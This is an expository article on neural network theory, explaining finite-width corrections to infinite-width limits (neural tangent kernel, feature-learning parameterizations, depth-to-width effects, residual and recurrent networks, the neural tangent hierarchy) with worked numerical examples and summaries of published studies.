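# Finite-width corrections and the late-training divergence of narrow and wide neural networks

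## Width, random initialization and the two infinite-width limits

An artificial neural network is a function made of layers of simple units called neurons, and the width N of a layer is the number of neurons in it. Much of the theory of deep learning describes networks with infinitely wide layers, because their training follows equations that people can analyse. Real networks have finite width, and the ways they differ from the infinite-width limit are called finite-width corrections. These corrections shrink as N grows, and theorists often calculate them in powers of 1/N. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares the infinite-width limit to the thermodynamic limit of physics, in which the behaviour of very many particles reduces to a few simple laws.

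The corrections matter in practice because people study and tune small models to predict how large ones will behave. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) compared networks that differed only in width and were trained on the same image or text examples in the same order. Early in training, the loss curves of reasonably wide networks nearly coincided. On CIFAR-5m, an easy dataset of five million small images, they stayed that close until the end of training. On harder data, the narrower networks eventually had higher loss than the wider ones, and this happened sooner the narrower the network was.

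### Random neurons and their averages

A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, called its preactivation h, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to it. The values φ(h) across a layer are its features, the network's internal description of the input. The depth L is the number of hidden layers, those between input and output. Training usually starts from a random initialization, with each weight drawn independently from a bell curve. Gradient descent then changes all the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss, which measures the error on the training data. The learning rate sets the size of the steps.

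Two networks of the same shape therefore differ from the outset. Theory can cope with this because so much of a network's behaviour depends on averages over neurons. One such average is the feature kernel,

Φ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(hᵢ(x)) φ(hᵢ(x′)),

which measures how similar two inputs look to a layer. At initialization the neurons of a wide layer act almost like independent draws, so by the law of large numbers Φ settles on a definite value as N grows. Each preactivation in the next layer is a sum of many independently weighted terms, and by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian. As *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes, repeating the argument layer by layer gives a closed recursion for the covariances of the whole untrained network. Quantities like Φ, which are random at finite width and deterministic at infinite width, go by the physicists'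 name of order parameters.

An average of N independent quantities has a variance proportional to 1/N, so it fluctuates by an amount of order 1/√N. These fluctuations also shift the mean of a nonlinear function of the average by a smaller amount, of order 1/N. Let q be the average, δ its deviation from the infinite-width value q∞, and F a nonlinear function. To second order, F(q) equals F(q∞) + F′δ + ½F″δ². Over many initializations the δ term averages to zero, but the δ² term does not, and it is of order 1/N. Each layer is a nonlinear function of the one below, and the outcome of training is a nonlinear function of all the layers, so almost every quantity has a mean shift of order 1/N. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) derived both scalings for networks during training in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*.

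For example, let q be the average of the squares of N independent standard normal numbers. As N grows, q approaches 1, and its standard deviation is √(2/N), which is 0.14 for N = 100 and 0.014 for N = 10,000. Suppose an error shrinks at rate q, so that a fraction exp(−qt) remains after time t. At infinite width, the fraction at t = 1 is 0.368. At finite width, the average fraction over draws is (1 + 2t/N)^(−N/2), which at t = 1 exceeds the infinite-width value by one percent for N = 100 (0.372) and by a hundredth of a percent for N = 10,000. Increasing the width a hundredfold therefore reduces the standard deviation of q tenfold and the shift in the average fraction a hundredfold. The relative shift also grows with time. At t = 5, the average for N = 100 is 0.0085, which is 26 percent above the infinite-width value of 0.0067, because draws with a slow rate add more to the average remaining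 error than draws with a fast rate subtract, and this imbalance grows relative to the infinite-width error.

### The training equation

In a real network a matrix plays the part of the single rate q. Let f_μ be the network's output on input μ, y_μ the target and Δ_μ = y_μ − f_μ the error. For P training examples and the squared loss (1/2P) Σ Δ_μ², gradient descent with learning rate η and very small steps moves the weights θ according to

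dθ/dt = (η/P) Σ_ν Δ_ν ∇f_ν,

where ∇f_ν is the gradient of the output on input ν with respect to all the weights. The output changes only because the weights do, so the chain rule gives

df_μ/dt = ∇f_μ · dθ/dt = (η/P) Σ_ν K_μν Δ_ν, with K_μν = ∇f_μ · ∇f_ν.

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Its entry K_μν determines how much a training step on example ν changes the output on example μ, so the rate of change of the output is the NTK times the error. This holds at every width. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) point out in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* that it also holds for inputs outside the training set. At finite width, K is random at initialization and changes as the weights change.

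Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the object and proved that, under the scaling they used, K becomes deterministic as N grows and stays constant during training. Everything then follows from linear algebra. The targets do not move, so dΔ/dt = −(η/P)KΔ. Split the error into components along the eigenvectors of K, the directions that K only stretches. Each component, or eigenmode, obeys its own equation, dΔ_k/dt = −λ_k Δ_k, whose solution is

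Δ_k(t) = Δ_k(0) exp(−λ_k t),

with λ_k the corresponding eigenvalue of (η/P)K. Modes with large eigenvalues go first. The eigenvalues can lie far apart: for 512 handwritten digits Jacot and colleagues found the top three to be 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The error in the first mode, which is nearly a constant function, halves in about 15 units of time. The second mode needs about 640 and the third about 890, with smaller eigenvalues still to come.

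They also compared kernels at widths 500 and 10,000, with ten random initializations of each. The mean kernels at the two widths were very close, but the narrow networks' kernels varied more between initializations. After 200 training steps, the narrow networks' kernel had visibly grown, while the wide networks' kernel had hardly changed. A larger kernel acts like a higher learning rate, which may be why the narrower networks learned faster in another of their tests. Whether a narrow network learns more slowly than a wide one therefore depends on how the network scales with N.

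### The kernel regime and the feature-learning regime

The choice that decides the matter looks like bookkeeping: how large a multiplier to put on the output. In the notation of Bordelon and Pehlevan, which Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, also use, the output is

f = (1/(γN)) w·φ(h),

where h holds the N preactivations of the last hidden layer, w holds the output weights, and γ is a constant called the richness. All weights start as standard normal draws, and the learning rate is γ²N.

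One hidden layer and one training example are enough to see what γ does. Let hᵢ = uᵢ·x/√D, where uᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i and D is the number of inputs. The derivative of f with respect to uᵢ is wᵢφ′(hᵢ)x/(γN√D). Multiplying by the learning rate and the error gives

dhᵢ/dt = γ Δ wᵢ φ′(hᵢ) |x|²/D.

Each neuron's speed is proportional to γ and independent of N. The effect on the output is the sum, over all neurons, of each neuron's movement times wᵢφ′(hᵢ)/(γN). Here γ cancels, leaving Δ|x|²/D times an average of wᵢ²φ′(hᵢ)² over the neurons. Learning the output weights adds a term of the same order. So at the start of training, the output learns at the same speed for any γ, and γ sets how far the features move in that time.

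As γ goes to zero, the features freeze. This is the kernel regime, also called lazy training. The scaling of Jacot and colleagues, often called the NTK parameterization, corresponds to γ = 1/√N, so a network of width 10,000 moves each preactivation by roughly a hundredth of its typical size. Such a network can still learn because the N small movements are coordinated. Each neuron shifts in the direction that, given its output weight, reduces the loss, and together these shifts change the output by an amount of order one.

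Keep γ fixed instead, and the features move by an amount that does not shrink with N. This is the feature-learning regime, also called rich or mean-field. The kernels still become deterministic at infinite width, but they now evolve during training, along a path that the equations of dynamical mean-field theory determine. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, worked out equivalent rules for initial weights and learning rates in deep networks and named them the maximal update parameterization, μP. They also proved that there is no middle way. Among all schemes in which multipliers, initial weights and learning rates scale as powers of N, any that neither blows up nor stands still has a limit of one kind or the other, never both. (The theorem assumes φ is tanh or a smoothed version of the common ReLU function. It fails for a linear network in which only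 the first layer trains.)

The kernel limit cannot represent feature learning because its feature kernel is the same after training as at initialization. A common way to reuse a trained network is to replace its output layer with a new one fitted to the features underneath, but in the kernel limit the earlier training contributes nothing to the result. Yang and Hu calculated both limits for Word2Vec, a method that turns words into vectors. The kernel limit placed the names of American cities and states essentially at random, while the feature-learning networks separated cities from states, and did so more cleanly as width increased.

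Lazy training comes from the scale of a network's output rather than from width itself. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model whose output starts near zero will train like its linear approximation if that output is multiplied by a large enough factor. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, found that the crossover between the lazy and feature-learning regimes occurs at an output scale corresponding to γ of order one. In their tests, fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks, the kind designed for images, did better with feature learning.

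The default settings of most software, known as the "standard parameterization", follow neither scheme exactly. In theory, they put networks in the kernel regime whenever the learning rate is small enough for stability. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) found that with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and language modelling, training still works at larger learning rates and features keep evolving in every hidden layer. This did not happen with the squared loss.

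What a comparison of widths means depends on the parameterization. Under the NTK parameterization, a narrow network learns features but a very wide one does not, so the two learn in different ways. Vyas and colleagues matched networks at width 128 and then widened them under each scheme. The wider networks trained more slowly under the NTK parameterization but slightly faster under μP, where they also approached their infinite-width limit at smaller widths.

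### Averaging many narrow networks

An ensemble is a group of networks, such as a thousand networks of width 100, trained from different random initializations on the same data in the same order, with their outputs averaged. For the squared loss, the expected loss of a single network exactly equals the loss of the predictor averaged over all initializations plus the variance of the outputs around that average. This variance is called the finite-width variance, and averaging E networks reduces it to 1/E of its single-network value.

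The averaged predictor may still do worse than an infinitely wide network. This remaining gap is the finite-width bias, and averaging more narrow networks does not close it. In the earlier arithmetic, at N = 100 and t = 5, individual draws scatter by 0.0061 around a mean of 0.0085. Averaging removes the scatter but leaves the mean above the infinite-width value of 0.0067. (Statisticians more often use "bias" for the distance from the truth and "variance" for scatter over training sets. Here the data stay the same and bias is measured from the infinitely wide network.) Nobody can train an infinitely wide network directly, so experimenters commonly use the widest network they can train as a substitute.

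Two studies differ on whether the variance or the bias is larger. Geiger and colleagues trained 20 networks at each width N on images of clothing and found that the output variance fell as 1/N in both regimes. Averaging the outputs of moderately wide networks improved performance about as much as widening them did, which suggests that variance caused most of the loss in performance at finite width. Vyas and colleagues found that the bias was much larger than the variance in their narrower networks.

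Part of the disagreement between these two studies may come from how they trained their networks. Geiger and colleagues used offline training, making repeated passes over a fixed set of at most 10,000 images until the network fitted all of them. Vyas and colleagues used online training, with fresh examples at every step. Online training loss also measures performance on new data, because the network can't lower it by memorizing examples. Offline training allows memorization, even of noise, so networks of different widths may then differ for reasons that have little to do with how well they learned the task.

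### Training time held fixed

Every limit described so far lets N grow while depth, data and training time stay fixed. The constancy theorem of Jacot and colleagues covers times from 0 to a fixed T. Yang and Hu restrict their results to training times that do not depend on width, and Bordelon and Pehlevan, in their 2022 paper, fix both training time and the number of examples.

In the calculation with the random rate q, the relative excess of the average remaining error over its infinite-width value is about t²/N, as long as that number is small. The excess vanishes as N grows with t fixed, but increases without bound if t grows while N stays fixed. If t grows in proportion to √N, the excess does not vanish. For example, with t = √N, the average error tends to e (about 2.7) times its infinite-width value as N grows.

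The squared loss is an important exception. According to *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019), Arora and colleagues proved that the NTK converges uniformly over all time for this loss. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide ReLU network, trained to the end, makes the same predictions as regression with the fixed kernel. These results are compatible with a widening relative gap because the error itself shrinks as exp(−t). A finite training set has a slowest mode, and once that mode has decayed, no error remains in which networks of different widths could differ. Online training on a rich source of data has no slowest mode, so some part of the task is always still being learned.

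That is roughly the situation of large language models. Lauditi and colleagues write that the fixed-time limit describes wide convolutional networks on simple image tasks but overestimates performance when the total data are large compared with the model. Vyas and colleagues also restrict their finding of agreement across widths to a fixed training time, and they make no claim about limits in which time and width grow together.

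## From 2019: corrections before training, and the ratio of depth to width

Depth matters as well as training time, and it has an effect even before training starts. Each layer adds its own random deviations to those from the layers below, so a deep network can be much further from the infinite-width limit than a shallow one of the same width. In ordinary feedforward networks, the size of the effect depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width, L/N. This dependence is different in networks that reuse their weights or have residual connections.

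### One hidden layer

An infinitely wide untrained network is a Gaussian process, which means that its outputs on any set of inputs, across random initializations, follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The distribution is slightly different at finite width, and *Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes* (Antognini, 2019) calculates the difference for networks with one hidden layer.

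The output of such a network is a sum of N independent terms, one for each neuron. Antognini built up the sum by merging neurons in pairs, again and again, and dividing by √2 each time to keep the variance the same. Every merger brings the distribution closer to a Gaussian. The remaining deviation is a combination of Hermite polynomials, a standard set of shapes for describing departures from a bell curve. Each merger multiplies the nth shape by 2^(1−n/2), and N neurons take log₂N rounds of mergers, so that shape ends up with a size proportional to N^(1−n/2). The third shape describes skew and would shrink only as 1/√N, but the usual initial weights are symmetric around zero and produce no skew. The largest correction is then the fourth:

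p(y) ≈ (Gaussian density) × [1 + (c/N)(z⁴ − 6z² + 3)], with z = y/σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the output, and c depends on the activation function and the weight distribution. For Gaussian weights and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, c is 0.625. With this c and N = 128, finite width hardly changes typical outputs but makes extreme ones noticeably more common. The density is 1.5 percent above the Gaussian value at zero, 15 percent above it at three standard deviations and 80 percent above it at four.

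Antognini sampled 100 million ReLU networks of width 128, with uniformly distributed weights, and found that the deviation had the predicted shape. As the width N increased from 8 to 148, the deviation's size fell as N^(−1.07), close to the predicted 1/N. Antognini left open whether training would shrink or enlarge the correction, but expected outputs to stay close to Gaussian.

### How depth compounds the randomness

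For ReLU networks with Gaussian weights, a short calculation covers any depth. Give each weight a variance of 2/N, the usual choice for ReLU, and let S_ℓ be the sum of the squared features in layer ℓ. Given layer ℓ, each preactivation in the next layer is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 2S_ℓ/N. ReLU keeps it half the time and otherwise replaces it with zero. Therefore

S_{ℓ+1} = S_ℓ × (1/N) Σᵢ 2bᵢgᵢ²,

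where each bᵢ is a coin flip, 0 or 1, and each gᵢ is a standard normal number. The mean of 2bg² is 2 × ½ × 1 = 1. Since g⁴ has mean 3, the mean of (2bg²)² is 4 × ½ × 3 = 6, which leaves a variance of 5. The average over N neurons then has mean 1 and variance 5/N, so its mean square is 1 + 5/N. Every layer has fresh weights, so the random factors of different layers are independent and their mean squares multiply. After L layers,

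E[S_L²] / E[S_L]² = (1 + 5/N)^L ≈ exp(5L/N).

This ratio, the normalised second moment, is 1 plus the square of the relative standard deviation. For N = 100 and L = 10 it is 1.63, so the standard deviation of S_L is 79 percent of its mean. For N = 1,000 and L = 10 it is 1.05, and the standard deviation is 23 percent of the mean. If the wider network also has ten times as many layers (L = 100), the ratio rises to 1.65 and the standard deviation to 80 percent, almost the same as for the first network.

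The same calculation extends Antognini's correction to deep networks. With Gaussian output weights, the output given S_L is Gaussian with variance proportional to S_L. Over many initializations, the output is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavy tails. Its excess kurtosis, the standard measure of heavy tails, is 3[(1 + 5/N)^L − 1]. This is 15/N for one hidden layer, in agreement with c = 0.625, and about 15L/N for several layers when L/N is small.

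Hanin and Nica (2018) derived the whole distribution of S_L in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*. The logarithm of the ratio of S_L to its mean is approximately Gaussian, with mean −β/2 and variance β, where β = 5L/N. For N = 100 and L = 10, the median network has an S_L of 0.78 times the mean, and 95 percent of networks fall between about 0.2 and 3.1 times the mean. When L equals N, the median is only 0.08 times the mean, because a few networks with very large values raise the mean. The gradient of the output with respect to the input has the same kind of distribution, so in very deep networks it is tiny for most initializations and huge for a few.

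If the layers have different widths, β is five times the sum of 1/N over the layers. One layer of width 10 adds as much randomness as ten layers of width 100, so a single narrow layer can undo the benefit of making every other layer wide.

The width and depth limits do not commute, so the behaviour of S_L in large networks depends on how N and L grow. If N goes to infinity first, S_L converges to its mean at every depth. If L goes to infinity first, S_L falls towards zero in almost every network. If they grow together at a fixed ratio, S_L stays random however large the network becomes.

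### The effect on the neural tangent kernel

The diagonal entry K(x, x) of the NTK determines how much a training step on x changes the output for x. It is the sum over all weights of the squared gradient of the output. The gradient for one weight is the feature entering that weight multiplied by the sensitivity of the output to the preactivation the weight feeds. The feature contains the random factors of the layers below and the sensitivity contains those of the layers above, so every term in the sum includes random factors from nearly the whole depth of the network.

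Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, made this precise for ReLU networks under the NTK parameterization. The mean of K(x, x) over initializations grows in proportion to depth and does not depend on width. Its normalised second moment scales as exp(5L/N), up to constant factors, where L is depth and N is width. So two very wide networks with the same architecture can learn at very different speeds from the first step if they are also very deep.

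They also calculated how much the kernel changes when gradient descent takes one step on x. Relative to the mean kernel, and per unit of learning rate, the average change scales as

(L²/(N·D)) exp(5L/N),

where D is the number of inputs. At fixed depth this shrinks as 1/N, in line with the proof by Jacot and colleagues that the kernel freezes. If depth grows in proportion to width, and D grows no faster, the change does not vanish. The NTK parameterization therefore guarantees the kernel regime only for networks that are much wider than they are deep. Hanin and Nica conjectured that there is a regime of "weak feature learning" at small but nonzero L/N, in which networks are stable enough to train and their kernels can still adapt to the data.

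### Recursions for other activation functions

The ReLU calculation is short because ReLU commutes with rescaling, so doubling a layer's preactivations doubles its features. Other activation functions need a more general method. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida (2021) tracked a small set of averages from layer to layer and kept terms up to order 1/N.

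For a single input, let G be the average variance of a preactivation in some layer. Given the layer below, this variance is itself a random number, because it is an average over only N neurons. Write V/N for how much it varies between initializations. When all layers have equal width, V obeys

V_{ℓ+1} = A_ℓ + χ_ℓ² V_ℓ.

The term A_ℓ is new noise from averaging over finitely many neurons in layer ℓ. The other term is inherited noise, where χ_ℓ is how much a small change in the variance at one layer changes the variance at the next. In the first layer V is zero, because sums of Gaussian weights times fixed inputs are exactly Gaussian.

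V levels off with depth if χ stays below 1, because each layer damps the noise it inherits, and grows exponentially if χ stays above 1. Practitioners usually choose initial weights so that signals neither explode nor vanish with depth. This choice, called critical initialization, puts χ at or close to 1, so the noise each layer adds accumulates without fading. For ReLU with weight variance 2/N, χ is exactly 1 and A is 5G², so the relative variance V/(NG²) grows by 5/N per layer. This matches the first term in the expansion of exp(5L/N) − 1. Roberts and Yaida found that the growth is also proportional to L/N for other activation functions at criticality, with different constants.

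The ratio L/N also controls the terms that a first-order calculation leaves out. In a deep linear network, where φ is the identity, Roberts and Yaida could calculate every moment. When L and N are large, the moment of order 2m is exp(m(m − 1)L/N) times its Gaussian value. The measure of non-Gaussianity is then about 2L/N at fourth order and about 12(L/N)² at sixth order. Each higher even order adds another power of L/N, so the series is useful when L/N is small, even if L is large.

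The ReLU formula shows roughly how small L/N must be for the first-order estimate to be accurate. For N = 1,000 and L = 10, the first-order estimate of the relative variance is 0.050 and the exact value is 0.051. For N = 100 and L = 10, the estimate is 0.50 and the exact value is 0.63, so the estimate is about a fifth too low. When L/N is well above 1, the expansion fails and networks vary greatly from one initialization to the next.

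Roberts and Yaida conclude that the best networks have a small but nonzero ratio of depth to width, L/N. They argue that networks become chaotic when the ratio is too large and can't learn features when it is zero. The claim about a ratio of zero holds in the kernel regime, but under μP networks can learn features even at that limit.

### Feynman diagrams for the kernel

Describing the NTK at order 1/N requires several more recursions like the one for V, and deriving them by hand takes pages of algebra. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2026) replaces most of the algebra with Feynman diagrams, a method from particle physics. Each diagram represents one term of a formula. Its outer lines stand for the quantities whose joint statistics one wants, such as preactivations or fluctuations of the NTK. The points where lines meet stand for Gaussian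 averages and for correlations inherited from the layer below, and together they determine the power of 1/N. To find a correction of a given order, one draws every diagram that the rules allow at that order and adds up the terms.

One of the quantities that describe how preactivations and the NTK vary together has two diagrams at order 1/N. In one, the lines meet at a single neuron, which gives new noise. In the other, they meet at two different neurons whose correlation comes from the layer below. These diagrams correspond to the two terms in the recursion for V. The first correction to the mean NTK has five diagrams, which Guillen and colleagues used to derive a recursion they believe was previously unpublished. They also proved that the rules extend to every order in 1/N.

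For ReLU and other functions with the same rescaling property, the diagrams confirm that the mean of K(x, x) has no finite-width correction at any order, while the means of the entries for two different inputs are corrected. On average, finite width therefore doesn't change a training example's effect on its own output, but it does change the example's effect on other examples, which is what matters for generalization.

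Guillen and colleagues tested their formulas on networks with GeLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. At the fourth layer, the corrected mean kernels closely matched averages over at least 100,000 sampled networks once the width exceeded about 20. This agreement is only for the average, and individual networks can vary widely. Across ReLU networks with N = 20 and L = 4, the squared activation norm has a standard deviation of 120 percent of its mean.

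They also proved that the NTK's statistics don't grow exponentially with depth at finite width if the initialization is critical at infinite width. In ReLU networks of width 200 with up to 30 layers, the mean kernel grew linearly with depth at the critical weight variance. It grew exponentially at larger variances and decayed at smaller ones.

### Convolutional networks

Guillen and colleagues studied only fully connected networks. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image, and the number of channels C is the natural measure of its width. In *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) varied C from 16 to 256 and depth from 2 to 32 layers, using tanh activations. They measured the relative variance of K(x, x) over 1,000 initializations of each architecture.

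At critical initialization, the results for different channel counts fell approximately on a single curve when plotted against L/C, as the theory of fully connected networks would suggest. With larger initial weights, the variance also grew with L/C, but the curves for different channel counts remained separate. With smaller weights, in the ordered regime, the variance stayed low at every depth. This is probably because gradients shrink as they pass back through an ordered network, so most of the NTK comes from the last few layers and reflects only the randomness in those layers.

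A kernel that barely varies between initializations may still change a lot during training. When Matveev and colleagues trained the networks to tell aeroplanes from frogs, the kernel generally rotated further as L/C increased, even in the ordered regime. Some of that rotation may occur because deep ordered networks need more training steps.

### Reusing one matrix

In a feedforward network, each layer has its own random weights. A recurrent network instead applies the same weight matrix W at every step of a sequence, so its effective depth is the number of steps t. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (Seleznova, 2026) studies the linear case, h_t = W h_{t−1}, which is a building block of some recent models for long sequences. In the infinite-width theory, this network behaves exactly like a feedforward one. At finite width, repeated multiplication by W amplifies the directions it happens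 to stretch, so deviations from the theory build up much sooner than in a feedforward network.

For complex Gaussian weights, which are common in these models, Seleznova derived an exact formula for the mean squared size of h_t. At infinite width it stays at its starting value, here set to 1. If t and N grow together with t = c√N, it instead approaches

(2/c²) sinh(c²/2).

The mean is 4 percent above the infinite-width value at t = √N, 81 percent above it at 2√N, ten times as large at 3√N, and about 186 times as large at 4√N. For small c the formula is close to 1 + t⁴/(24N²). At fixed t, this correction falls faster with width than 1/N, but it grows with the fourth power of the number of steps, so it becomes large near t = √N.

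For a width of 1,024, √N is only 32, while models built for long sequences may read thousands of items. By contrast, a feedforward network with 4√N layers has a depth-to-width ratio of 4/√N, which goes to zero as N grows. Even when the ratio does not go to zero, the mean squared size in a feedforward network stays at 1 and only the scatter grows, whereas in a recurrent network the mean itself explodes.

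Gradients travelling back through the sequence grow at the same rate. With real weights the growth is at least as large, and in Seleznova's simulations it was faster in recurrent networks with ReLU than in linear ones. The theorem covers only linear recurrences before training.

### Why residual connections change the picture

In a residual network, each layer adds a change to the features it receives instead of replacing them. Most very deep networks have such connections. In the linear version,

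Y_ℓ = Y_{ℓ−1} + (1/√L) W_ℓ Y_{ℓ−1},

where each entry of W_ℓ has variance 1/N. The factor 1/√L makes each layer's contribution smaller as the network gets deeper. On average, a layer multiplies the squared norm of Y by 1 + 1/L, so L layers multiply it by (1 + 1/L)^L, which never exceeds e.

The scatter also stays bounded. The random term W_ℓ Y_{ℓ−1} changes the squared norm mainly through its component along Y_{ℓ−1}, which is small in a wide network. Each layer's factor has a variance of 4/(LN) plus a smaller term, so L layers together give a relative variance of about 4/N, which does not depend on depth. In a network of width 100, the squared norm has a standard deviation of about 20 percent of its mean, whether the network has a hundred layers or a million. A linear network with 100 layers of the same width and no residual connections has a standard deviation of about 250 percent.

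The residual connection and its scaling both matter. Without the factor 1/√L, each layer would double the squared norm on average, and the relative variance would still grow by about 1.5/N per layer. Roberts and Yaida likewise found that residual connections raise a network's optimal depth-to-width ratio.

The residual calculation assumes that the layers have independent weights. The first training step destroys that independence, because the update to each layer depends on the weights of all the others. In *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, Zhang and Hayou (2026) proved that after any fixed number of steps under μP, the output still approaches the same limit whether width grows first, depth grows first or both grow together. Their result requires gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. The output's root-mean-square error relative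 to the limit is at most a constant times N^(−1/2) + L^(−1/2).

Without clipping, almost all networks still approach the common limit, but rare initializations produce updates so large that the mean squared output after a single step diverges as depth grows.

In regression experiments with up to 12,288 layers, Zhang and Hayou found that the error due to finite width stayed close to N^(−1/2) over 15 training steps, the same scaling as for the fluctuations of order parameters in a shallow network. The error due to finite depth fell roughly as 1/L, faster than the theorem guarantees. Outputs also approached a common value along different growth paths for residual networks with each of five nonlinear activation functions, which the proof does not cover. Scaled residual connections thus stop errors from building up with depth, but errors may still build up with training time, because the theorem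 fixes the number of steps and its constant can depend on that number.

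## 2019 to 2022: first corrections to training, and the role of dataset size

Under the NTK parameterization, the kernel stays constant during training only at infinite width. In September 2019, two pairs of researchers published the same equations for how it changes in finite-width networks. Later experiments showed that finite width can make a trained network better or worse, depending on the architecture, and that the performance lost to finite width depends on how much data the network trains on.

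### A chain of equations for the kernel

The NTK depends on the weights, so the chain rule that gave the training equation for the output f also gives one for the kernel:

dK_μν/dt = (η/P) Σ_ρ K₃(μ, ν, ρ) Δ_ρ, with K₃(μ, ν, ρ) = ∇K_μν · ∇f_ρ.

K₃ is a third-order tensor, an array with three indices. Its entry for examples μ, ν and ρ determines how much a training step on ρ changes the influence of ν on μ. K₃ also depends on the weights, so its own rate of change involves a fourth-order tensor K₄ = ∇K₃ · ∇f, and so on without end. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, named this chain the neural tangent hierarchy. The hierarchy is exact at every width for gradient descent with very small steps, but nobody can solve an infinite chain of equations, so it has to be cut off at some order.

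A linear network with one hidden layer and a single training example shows the pattern. Let |x|² = D, and include the learning rate γ²N in the kernels. Then

K = (1/N) Σᵢ (wᵢ² + hᵢ²), K₃ = 4γ²f, K₄ = 4γ²K, K₅ = 16γ⁴f,

and every second level repeats with another factor of 4γ². Under the NTK parameterization γ² is 1/N, so K₃ and K₄ are of order 1/N at initialization, and K₅ and K₆ are of order 1/N².

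Huang and Yau proved that the tensors have the same sizes in deep networks with smooth activation functions, up to logarithmic factors in N. Flipping the sign of every output weight flips the sign of the odd-order tensors, so they average to zero over initializations, and only their random variation between initializations remains.

K₄ determines how fast K₃ changes, so K₃ may have grown to order (1 + t)/N after time t. Huang and Yau's bound on the speed of the NTK is the same, up to logarithms. Integrating this bound over time shows that the NTK moves by at most about t²/N in total once t is larger than 1. The combination t²/N also gave the excess error in the earlier example with a random rate, although that rate differed between networks and stayed constant within each one.

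Huang and Yau cut the chain at level p by holding K_p at its initial value. Cutting at p = 2 freezes the NTK, while cutting at p = 4 lets the NTK and K₃ move. Their bound on the resulting error in the outputs contains the factor (t/√N)^p, so each extra level multiplies the bound by roughly t/√N. Extra levels therefore tighten the bound considerably when t is far below √N, but not when t exceeds √N.

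Ignoring logarithmic factors, the theorem covers times up to at most N^(p/(2p+2)). For N = 10,000, this limit is 22 at p = 2 and 40 at p = 4, and it stays below √N = 100 however large p is. A second limit, of order √(λN/P), applies when the training set size P is large or when λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the initial NTK on the training set, is small.

The truncated chain describes all of training only if training finishes within these limits. Huang and Yau showed that gradient descent fits a training set of P examples in time if the width N is larger than about (P/λ)³. Even with λ = 1, a thousand examples would require a width of about a billion. They remark that practical networks are narrower than P³, so for real networks the theorem covers only the early part of training.

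### Reading off the power of N

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, found a counting rule that gives the size of each term in a line or two. It applies to averages, over initializations, of products of the output f and its derivatives with respect to the weights. Count each f or derivative of f as one factor. Link two factors if they contain derivatives with respect to the same weight and the expression sums over that weight. The factors then fall into groups, and the average is at most of order N^s, where

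s = (number of even-sized groups) + ½ (number of odd-sized groups) − ½ (number of factors).

For example, the mean NTK has two factors in one group, so s = 1 − 1 = 0 and the mean NTK does not depend on width to leading order.

For the average speed of the NTK at initialization, K₃ contributes terms such as

Σ_ab (∂²f(x₁)/∂θ_a∂θ_b) (∂f(x₂)/∂θ_a) (∂f(x₃)/∂θ_b),

and the training equation multiplies them by the error y₃ − f(x₃). The part with the target y₃ averages to zero, because K₃ does. The other part has four factors, three of them linked by derivatives and f(x₃) on its own. That makes two odd groups, so s = 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, and the NTK moves at an average speed of order 1/N.

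The rule is easiest to understand in a linear network with one hidden layer. Each factor contributes 1/√N from the output scaling and a sum over neurons. A Gaussian average vanishes unless the weights match in pairs, so factors must share neurons. Each set of factors that shares a neuron must have an even number of members, and it leaves one free sum, which contributes N. An even group can therefore have its own neuron, while an odd group must share one with another odd group.

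Dyer and Gur-Ari tested the rule on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, using 1,000 initializations at each width. The kernel's average speed fell as a power of width, with exponents of −0.98 for linear networks, −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh, against a predicted −1. The rule gives only an upper bound, and some averages shrink faster. They proved it for linear networks, for ReLU networks when all the inputs are the same, and for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, but it remained a conjecture for general deep networks. The rule also doesn't give the coefficients, which the later diagrams of Guillen and colleagues supply. *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) extended the construction to networks with convolutions, skip connections and pooling.

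Knowing the sizes, Dyer and Gur-Ari could calculate the first correction to training. K₅ and higher tensors matter only at order 1/N², so they froze K₄ and integrated down the chain. Leaving out the sums over examples, the result is

K(t) − K(0) ≈ ∫₀ᵗ K₃ Δ(t′) dt′ + ∫₀ᵗ ∫₀^t′ K₄ Δ(t″) Δ(t′) dt″ dt′,

with K₃ and K₄ at their initial values and the error Δ decaying as it would under the initial kernel. If the slowest mode of the error decays in a time T, the double integral levels off at order T², and the kernel's total shift is of order T²/N. The correction is therefore larger for tasks that the network learns slowly, and it need not level off at all if training keeps reaching slower modes.

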